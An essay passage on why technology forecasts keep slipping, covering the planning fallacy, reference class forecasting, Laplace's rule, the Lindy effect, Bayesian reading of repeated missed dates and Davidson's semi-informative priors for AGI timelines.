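People underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has usually run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

The best-known experiment involved smaller projects. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses and asked for their most accurate prediction of when they would hand them in. On average, they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and only 29.7% finished by the date they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 48.6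 days, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date. The averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

In another of their experiments, students talked aloud while they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their remarks described how the work would go, 3% mentioned possible problems and 1% mentioned problems they had met before. When asked, they could remember missing earlier dates, but they blamed temporary, one-off causes more than they did when explaining a friend's lateness. ITER's managers gave the same kind of reason when they blamed the pandemic for delays. Such a reason can be true and still be a poor guide to the next project, which will meet some other one-off cause.

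The planning fallacy probably explains a good deal of the lateness in the table. It can't explain a date that never gets closer, though, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a forecaster always expects the remaining work to take half as long as it really will. With twelve years of work left, she says six. Two years later, with ten left, she says five. Her date has moved one year in two, a slip rate of 0.5, and her forecast distance is shrinking. In general:

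slip rate = 1 − (predicted time ÷ actual time)

For the theses this gives 1 − (33.9 ÷ 55.5), or about 0.4. Musk's slip rate of 0.9 would require the work to take ten times as long as he forecasts each time. Underestimating the work by a constant factor, however large, always gives a slip rate below 1, so it can't fully explain the forecasts for games and fusion.

The Horizon Report also fits badly because its panels were predicting when thousands of other people would change how they taught, not when they would finish their own work. In the last of Buehler and colleagues' experiments, observers overestimated how long someone else would take to finish a task. That tendency may partly explain the IEA's low forecasts for solar power, an industry it watched from outside, and Brooks's date for driverless taxis. This is only an analogy, since guessing when a stranger will finish an hour's computer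 assignment is very different from forecasting a world market.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Kahneman's remedy was to ask how long similar projects usually take, rather than how this one will go. The group of past cases is the *reference class*, and the method is *reference class forecasting*. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy*, from a professional body for project managers, describes three steps. The planner collects a sample of similar projects, works out the distribution of their results, and compares the new project with it. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, put a simplified version into practice by comparing the predicted and actual costs of a large sample of them.

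In an invented example, a planner expects a project to take five years and finds ten similar ones. They took 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 times as long as their planners had predicted. The median is 1.6, so the new project has about an even chance of finishing within eight years. Eight of the ten finished within twice their predicted time, so a planner who wants an 80% chance of being on time should allow ten years.

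Buehler and colleagues tested something close to this on 123 students, who had to do a one-hour computer assignment within one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third recalled this too, then described how the new assignment might turn out the same way.

| | Predicted | Actual | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error |
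|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and linked it to the task | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past had almost no effect on the students' predictions until they connected it with the task at hand. Making the connection removed the bias, so that predictions were too late about as often as too early, but the errors were as large as before. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, and simply predicting the same for this assignment would have been far too pessimistic.

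The method also needs a class of comparable past projects. *Planning Fallacy*, an online essay that recommends the method, limits it to projects that are broadly similar to earlier ones. A new tokamak can be compared with many other big scientific machines, but there are no earlier fusion power plants. A class of finished projects also leaves out the unfinished ones, like the four missing theses, and those unfinished cases matter most for a technology that might never arrive.

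### Promises that raise money

Buehler and colleagues mention in passing that promoters of large construction projects may give optimistic figures on purpose, to win approval. Sociologists have built an approach called the sociology of expectations on a broader version of this idea that doesn't require anyone to lie (Brown and Michael, *A Sociology of Expectations*, 2003; Borup, Brown and colleagues, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, a journal editorial, 2006).

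Before anyone can buy a technology, its developers have to attract money, staff and political support with promises about what it will do. Brown and Michael argue that promises therefore have practical effects in the present. Harro van Lente, who co-wrote the 2006 editorial, saw this in the 1990s among engineers working on membranes for filtering liquids and gases. They wanted to know what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding. Each firm that joined for fear of missing out gave the others a reason to take the field seriously.

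Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the usual sequence as a cycle of promises and requirements. Someone makes a vague promise about a possible world. Funders and researchers turn it into specific functions that the technology must perform, which gives a project its budget and some protection from outside pressure. The results may or may not narrow the gap between the promise and the technology, and the cycle begins again. In other fields, expectations rise and collapse much as they do in Gartner's hype cycle, and sometimes grow again later in a slightly different form.

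None of this determines a number of years, but promises would plausibly cluster at a few years away because a date fifty years off won't persuade an investor and a date next spring would soon be missed. Two of the earlier cases fit this explanation. People who speak publicly about AI give earlier dates than people who answer surveys, and carmakers promised their 2021 fleets while competing for investors.

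Fusion is the standard example, but it fits the sociological explanation less well than one would expect. The American planners of 1976 warned that an arbitrary budget might never produce a reactor, and the official date in 1984 was 40 to 50 years away. These are odd things to write if the purpose of a date is to raise money. The AI Futures Project is also hard to fit, because its members publish some of the earliest dates in the field but want companies to slow down. A sociologist could answer that alarm attracts attention and money just as promise does. That may be right, but if the approach can explain early dates from both enthusiasts and frightened people, and late dates as signs that a promise has worn out, it doesn't rule out much.

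Brown and Michael also observed that people tend to redefine their past expectations to fit what happened, and this observation holds up better. The NMC did this when it defended its repeated forecasts by saying that mobile learning was no longer what it had been. The IEA came close to doing the same when it said that its outlook has never been a forecast.

### Old dates that nobody checks

An old prediction is easier to redefine if its wording was vague. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn how accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead had been and found that most were hard to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no figure for reliability. Another, from 1983, was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for a significant number of farms by 2000,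 with no definition of large or significant. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies, including their funders, had later checked the forecasts.

The Horizon Report ran for fifteen years before EDUCAUSE published its look back at three old forecasts, and a year later the report stopped giving dates. A panel that never has to explain why games are still two to three years away can keep saying so without consequence. This may be the simplest explanation for a slip rate of exactly 1, because a forecaster who copies last year's answer will produce that rate without considering how much work remains.

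However, checking forecasts against results doesn't seem to make forecasters less optimistic. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to predict when they would finish tasks in the coming week, they told some of them that the purpose was to compare predictions with results. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. Across both groups, coursework took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and students were on average 74% sure of their dates but met 37% of them. Brooks's yearly scorecards haven't stopped Musk from making new forecasts, and the IEA's solar projections changed little despite new figures every year. Public scoring mainly helps readers, who can see which forecasters to discount.

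### Problems that appear late

A forecaster can count only the work she knows about. If she lists twenty years of work, and each year she completes one year of it but discovers one more, she will sincerely say "twenty years" every year, and her slip rate will be 1. If she discovers two more each year, her slip rate will be 2. Unlike ordinary optimism, newly discovered work can produce every value in the table from 0 upwards.

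Speech recognition roughly followed this pattern, since ordinary speech in a noisy room became the main obstacle only after software could handle words spoken one at a time. Similarly, rare events on city streets held up driverless cars long after they could manage motorways.

Fusion is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. The planners of 1976 knew about the problems with materials and tritium but had hardly begun work on them, so they had little idea how long that work would take. Funding also stopped, which delays work much as a new problem does. Games in teaching are an even weaker example, because the panels could see most of the obstacles when they voted.

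Since 2020, the list of unsolved problems in AI has shortened faster than researchers worked through them one by one. Competition mathematics and postgraduate exam questions looked like separate projects that would each take years, but general-purpose language models improved at both at once. The solar industry benefited in a similar but smaller way, because the factories that supplied the panels also brought down their cost.

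### Whether memory creates the pattern

All these explanations assume that there is a pattern to explain, and there might not be much of one. People have no reason to quote an old forecast when the technology arrives on time, but they joke about the ones that arrive late. Fusion and self-driving cars come up in discussions like this one because they are late. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, an online discussion of old predictions, warns that anyone who picks predictions unsystematically will end up with the ones that were right and the ones that were spectacularly wrong. Muehlhauser similarly found that people who think long-range forecasting is possible list a few prescient examples, while skeptics list a few disasters.

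The way to avoid this problem is to score every item on a list written before the results were in. The most famous such list is in *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the nuclear strategist and futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener named a hundred technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight technical experts to rate each item on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What?" for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the items had an average rating of "Okay" or better, the threshold for counting as accurate.

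Three of the four best-rated items concerned computers and communication: cheap high-capacity communication, the use of computers throughout business, and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation, and another was about using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The economist John Kay also thought Kahn and Wiener had expected too much of nearly every field except electronics. He added that some of what they foresaw, such as automated grocery stores, was feasible but unwanted.

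Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the items. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant only that most of the items had a good chance. He rejects this reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations and gives them odds of up to five to one in favour, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the main hundred were more than 83% likely. That implies they expected at least 83 successes, but they got about 45. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general knowledge question are right 70% to 80% of the time.

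An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), found a similar success rate. It compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did no better than other people, and predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

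These lists suggest that technology forecasts usually fail to come true within the stated period, so a late technology needs no special explanation. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it. Mullins reached the same conclusion for forecasts of ten years or more. Taken alone, these findings would mean that the apparent habit of giving dates that are too early is an illusion.

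A forecast's timing error can be calculated only if the event it predicted has happened. Mullins could calculate one for 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. Some of the remaining 187 predicted that things would stay as they were, so they can't be early or late, but many concerned events that still hadn't happened. If half of the 236 were late and all of the 187 were too, about seven in ten of the forecasts would be late. The true share is somewhere between half and seven in ten.

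The gap is widest for forecasts from expert panels. Mullins had 58 of these, nearly all from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND study. Nineteen had come true, on average six years earlier than the panels expected. The other 39 had not happened, or nobody could find a date for them. Fusion power, the one people remember, is among these.

Mullins also compared forecasting methods. She counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a 20-year forecast could be six years early or late and still count.

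| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend in numbers | 80 | 48% |
| Judging a trend in words | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |
| Random guess (theoretical) | – | 21% |

In the table, experts appear to do worse than chance, but the difference from a random guess was not statistically significant, and Muehlhauser doesn't find the random baseline convincing. The methods were also used on different questions. The experts' forecasts were mostly about inventions that didn't exist in 1964, while half of the numerical trends came from a United Nations report on the growth of towns, and population is much easier to extrapolate than the development of personality drugs. Fye and colleagues, who looked only at technology, also found quantitative methods the most accurate, but thought experts were better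 at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods better at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, experts weren't better at predicting whether something would happen, since a third of the events they forecast had happened, compared with two-thirds of those forecast from numerical trends.

None of these retrospectives followed one source as it repeated a forecast, so none shows how common a slip rate near 1 is. People probably remember fusion as more unusual among late technologies than it is, but the American programme did move its own date by 27 years.

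### What separates the technologies that arrived

Four features separate the technologies that stalled from those that came, at least among the cases with a clear outcome.

| | Measured trend | Steady funding | Few dependent adopters | Useful in partial form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Yes | Yes, from subsidies and sales | Yes | Yes, one panel works |
| Driverless taxis | Yes, crashes per mile | At Waymo, but not at most rivals | Yes, an operator and its regulators | Yes, one city at a time |
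| Fusion power | For gain, but not for materials or tritium | No | Yes | No |
| Games in teaching | No | No | No, each teacher has to choose one | Yes, in a single course |
| AI | For tasks with checkable answers | Yes, so far | For AI research, but not for ordinary work | Yes |

It is easy to find four features that fit four known outcomes, so these features need testing on other cases. The James Webb telescope had a single customer, continued funding and no use until it was complete, and it launched 14 years after its first planned date. Computers and communication, the field where Kahn and Wiener's predictions did best, had measured trends and plenty of early uses, while human hibernation had neither. Missile defence suggests that money alone is not enough, because the United States has paid for it for decades and Albright's panel still put the cheap, effective version among the four worst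 predictions.

Forecasters can extend a measured trend and find out within a year or two if they are wrong. The best such trend for AI is the task time horizon, but it covers only work with checkable answers, and METR has no comparable curve for open-ended jobs. There is therefore a measured trend behind forecasts that AI will soon automate coding, but not behind forecasts that it will surpass people at everything.

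Forecasts that depend on *funding* slip when the money doesn't come, as fusion's did when oil became cheap. AI funding depends on investors and a few large companies continuing to expect good returns, and a sharp fall in that funding would push AI dates later too. AI has an advantage over fusion here because it already brings in revenue.

AI earns revenue because it is useful before it is complete. A chatbot that gets some things wrong is still worth paying for, and each version brings in customers and helps its makers learn what to fix. A half-built fusion plant generates no electricity, so its builders get neither the income nor the practice. However, a technology that arrives gradually is harder to forecast because there is no obvious date to predict.

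AI thresholds differ most in their number of *dependent adopters*, the people who each have to change what they do before the technology counts as having arrived. A handful of firms can reach the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder threshold by themselves, using tools they build and already rely on. If the threshold is AI doing most ordinary office work, millions of employers have to buy it, trust it and reorganise around it. Students took up ChatGPT quickly because each could decide alone, but most workplaces are more like the universities that never adopted games.

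## What a run of missed dates says about the next forecast

Forecasters who have said for thirty years that a technology is about seven years away may have been too optimistic every time, as the panels that forecast classroom games were. But seven years may also have been the right estimate each time.

### A wait that never gets shorter

The *hazard rate* is the chance that something arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. For some events this chance never changes. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives the example of an excited atom that takes 20 minutes on average to decay. Someone who learns that the atom has lasted 15 minutes should still expect it to last another 20, because the news "simply resets the clock".

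A technology would behave like this if it depended on a lucky discovery that somebody was equally likely to make in any year. The chance that people are still waiting would then be:

chance of no arrival after t years = e^(−t ÷ mean wait)

If a technology arrives at a constant rate with a mean wait of 10 years, the chance that it has still not arrived falls to 50% after 6.9 years, the median wait. The median is shorter than the mean because a few very long waits pull the average up. A forecaster who knew the rate would give an even-chance date 6.9 years away in 1990, and again in 2000 and 2010 if the technology had still not arrived. The forecast date would slip by one year per year, a slip rate of 1, even though the forecaster had made no error.

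The same model gives a 5% chance (e^−3) of going 30 years without arrival, so about one such technology in twenty would take that long even if the forecaster had the rate exactly right. The delay matters more if the 10-year mean was a guess. If the true mean wait is 30 years, the chance of waiting at least 30 is 37%, about seven times as high as with a mean of 10. A forecaster who was unsure between the two means should now strongly favour the longer one.

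### When nobody knows the hazard rate

Usually nobody knows the rate, and the years of waiting are part of the evidence about it. In the 18th century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the simplest way to use that evidence when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far.

For a technology, call the unknown yearly chance of arrival p, and suppose that at the outset every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. For a given p, the chance of n years without success is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is 1 ÷ (n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 years without success is 1 ÷ (n + 2). So if n years have already passed without success, the chance that the next year also fails is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). That leaves:

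chance of arrival next year = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

Under *Laplace's rule of succession*, a technology that has failed to arrive in each of the past n years has a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of arriving in the next year. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together gives the chance that it won't arrive in the next t years, (n + 1) ÷ (n + 1 + t). This equals one half when t is n + 1, so the median further wait is n + 1 years.

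| Years without arrival | Chance next year, known rate (mean wait 10 years) | Median further wait | Chance next year, unknown rate | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 6.9 years | 50% | 1 year |
| 10 | 9.5% | 6.9 years | 8.3% | 11 years |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6.9 years | 3.1% | 31 years |
| 70 | 9.5% | 6.9 years | 1.4% | 71 years |

Under Laplace's rule, each year without success adds a year to the forecast wait, so the predicted date moves two years later. This slip rate of 2 matches Turchi's recollection of fusion. An unbiased forecaster can keep pushing the date back in this way because each year without success is evidence that the technology is harder than people thought.

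Laplace's rule can give different forecasts from the same record, depending on how the record is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. Both want the chance that the next ten will be quiet too. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets two-thirds. The other treats it as ten trials of a year each and gets 11/21, or 52%. Their answers differ because the first assumed an even chance of an earthquake in the first decade, while the second made the much stronger assumption of an even chance in the first year.

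Sevilla and Erdil fix this by dividing time ever more finely. After T years without success:

chance of no arrival in the next t years = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ T)

Both seismologists would now say 50%, and the median further wait is exactly T. The new formula gives the same answer whether time is measured in years or months, but according to the paper that proposed it, the formula performs badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and people have not been watching for long.

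### The Lindy effect and its limits

The idea that a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has is also called the *Lindy effect*, after a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss show business. In the usual version, a show that has run for two weeks can expect another two weeks, and one that has run for two years can expect another two years. By the same reasoning, the wait for a technology that has not arrived will probably last about as long again as it already has.

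*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signs of alien technology might last, shows that if the expected remaining life is always proportional to the present age, lifetimes must follow a power law. The hazard rate is then inversely proportional to age, so at 40 years it is half what it was at 20. Laplace's rule gives nearly the same pattern, but very long waits remain so likely that the average wait is infinite and only the median is useful.

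The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made a similar argument after visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit came at no special moment, so it had an even chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. If it was, the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

Caves objected to Gott's use of this as a universal rule. It gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. For a timer that has run for 20 minutes and will go off at 30, it gives a two-thirds chance that at least 10 more minutes remain, when exactly 10 do. The rule ignores everything except age, so it fails whenever people know something about how long such things usually last. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, makes the same point about a month-old building,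 which nobody should expect to come down in another month.

The James Webb telescope shows how far off the rule can be. By mid-2018 people had been waiting 21 years for it, so the formula would have given an even chance of launch by about 2039 and a 14% chance within three and a half years. But engineers had nearly finished the telescope, and it launched three and a half years later. The rule is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only a project's age, but a poor one for someone who can see how much of the work is done.

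### A panel that always says "five years"

If a panel says "five years" whether or not a technology is near, its forecast should not change a reader's opinion of when the technology will arrive. The forecast is like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, which gives no information about the weather and is no evidence that the temperature isn't 20.

Bayes' rule puts this into numbers. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. When a panel makes an announcement:

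new odds = old odds × (chance of the announcement if the technology is near ÷ chance of the announcement if it is not)

For a panel that always makes the same announcement, both chances are 100%. The fraction is 1 and the odds do not change.

In practice, a reader has to learn from a panel's record whether it is competent or stuck. In an invented example, a technology has a 10% chance of arriving in the next five years. This is the *base rate*, the chance before anyone hears from the panel, and it already accounts for the years of waiting. (Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 10% for something that people have been trying to build for 45 years.) The reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel is competent and a 10% chance that it is stuck. A competent panel announces "within five years" for 80% of the technologies that are that close and 20% of those that are not. A stuck panel announces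 it every time.

A panel with no track record has an 82% chance of announcing that a technology is near when it is, and a 28% chance when it is not. Its announcement multiplies the odds of arrival by 2.9, which raises the chance from 10% to 25%.

Now suppose the panel has announced the technology three times, each time after the previous date had passed, and has been wrong every time. A competent panel has only a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of doing this, while a stuck one would always do it. The reader's confidence that the panel is competent therefore falls from 90% to 7%. A fourth announcement raises the odds of arrival by only 4%, which puts the chance of arrival at 10.4%.

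The reader may also have an independent measure of progress, such as results on a test that has tracked similar technologies well. If 70% of technologies within five years of arriving have passed a certain mark on the test, and only 10% of the others have, then passing the mark multiplies the odds that a technology is within five years of arriving by 7, and falling short divides them by 3.

| Evidence on progress | No panel | Announcement by a panel with no record | Announcement by a panel with three misses |
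|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 10.4% |
| Technology has passed the mark | 44% | 70% | 45% |
| Technology has not passed the mark | 3.6% | 9.8% | 3.7% |

The three misses leave the panel's announcement with almost no value as evidence, but they never push the chance that the technology arrives below what it would be with no panel. Someone who concludes from the misses that it won't arrive this time either is treating a nearly uninformative announcement as evidence against it. That would make sense only if the panel were more likely to make its announcement when the technology was far off, for example because it promised quick results whenever progress was poor and its funding was at risk.

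The years that passed without the technology arriving can lower the base rate, as in Laplace's rule, but they would do so even if the panel had never made a forecast.

Two of the example's assumptions can overstate the evidence. It treats the three misses as separate mistakes, but a competent panel could have made one mistake and repeated it, which would make the misses weaker evidence against it. It also assumes that the panel had not seen the test results. If the panel made its announcement because of those results, counting both would count the same evidence twice.

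### Davidson's prior for AI

Davidson used a more careful version of Laplace's rule to estimate when someone would build AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and afterward learned only how much effort went into the research each year and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asked what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

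Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% by the end of 2036. Davidson thought this was too high because the rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of trying. If this probability is 1 in N, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1 in (N + n).

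| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2021, after 64 failed years | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 114 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 164 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 364 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |

To choose a value, Davidson looked at four reference classes. He considered the most informative to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures missing from the list. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society, how many such technologies one could sensibly expect in a decade, and the chance that mathematicians settle a well-known conjecture in a given year (about 1 in 170). He chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central figure of 1 in 300. He called this a *semi-informative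 prior*, a starting probability that uses a little outside knowledge.

Davidson then replaced calendar years with measures of effort, because AI research was growing quickly. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 8% if each 1% increase in researchers' total years of work counts as a trial, and to 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest AI training run does. After combining these versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an overall chance of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

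The table also shows that AI researchers' long record of failure is only weak evidence that success can't be near, except for people who first expected it to come quickly. For someone who started with a yearly chance of 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lowered it only to 1 in 364. Anyone who gave AGI a very low chance by 2036 must have thought from the start that it would take centuries, and the missed dates add little to that case.

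High initial optimism can leave a forecaster more pessimistic after a run of missed dates. In a forum discussion, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson imagined someone who began with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule, which gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. By 2020 that person would be more than 90% sure that AGI is impossible and would put the chance of it arriving by 2036 below 2%. Someone with the same initial doubt but a first-year chance of 1 in 100 would still put it at about 6%.

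### Objections to the prior

The starting date is partly arbitrary. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, Davidson's estimate for 2036 is 12% if serious work began in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 3.3% if it began around 1650, when philosophers started trying to represent thought in symbols. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the date matters much less, and the estimates are 4.8% and 2.3%.

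The reference classes are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, notes that the choice of classes makes a very big difference to the result. Davidson called all his arguments from them fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. A commenter on the guide's repost on the forum LessWrong went further and argued that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI at all. That is too harsh. Nobody can measure the first-year chance, but it is just a way of stating how long one expected the work to take. A chance of 1 in 300, for example, means an even chance of success within about 300 years.

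The most serious objection is that the method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson listed this among its weaknesses and said that for some people it leaves out the most important evidence. In 2021 this made his near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were clearly far from AGI. He suggested a simple correction, assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which lowered his estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

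By late 2026 the omission works the other way. To get from 4.6% to an even chance, a reader needs evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who give a similar milestone about even odds before 2028, are in effect claiming to have evidence at least that strong. Whether they do depends on the measurements of AI progress, which a starting probability doesn't affect. Davidson similarly argued that a forecaster who can measure the rate of progress towards a goal, as with the number of transistors on a chip, should extend that trend instead of using his method.

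### Comparing probabilities with results

A single technology that stays the same number of years away isn't enough to show whether its forecasters are wrong, because an honest forecaster who gave it the same chance of arriving each year would produce the same series. Forecasts for many technologies provide a better test. If a forecaster gives each of forty technologies an even chance of arriving within seven years, about twenty should arrive in time. A sound forecaster would see between 14 and 26 arrive about 96% of the time, so a result of eight would be strong evidence of optimism. This assumes that the forecasts are fairly independent, which the carmakers' dates for driverless cars were not.

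Forecasters are *well calibrated* when their stated probabilities match how often things happen. Kahn and Wiener, with their hundred innovations for the year 2000, were not. But good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose ten of forty technologies arrive on time. Ann gave every one of them a 25% chance. Ben gave ten of them a 70% chance, of which seven arrived, and the other thirty a 10% chance, of which three arrived. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ann's forecasts don't help us tell which technologies are more likely to arrive on time.

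Ann's *Brier score* is 0.19 and Ben's is 0.12. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

Davidson proposed testing his own method in this way, by listing things that people in 1920 expected to matter greatly in the twentieth century, applying the method to each, and checking whether the probabilities matched what happened.
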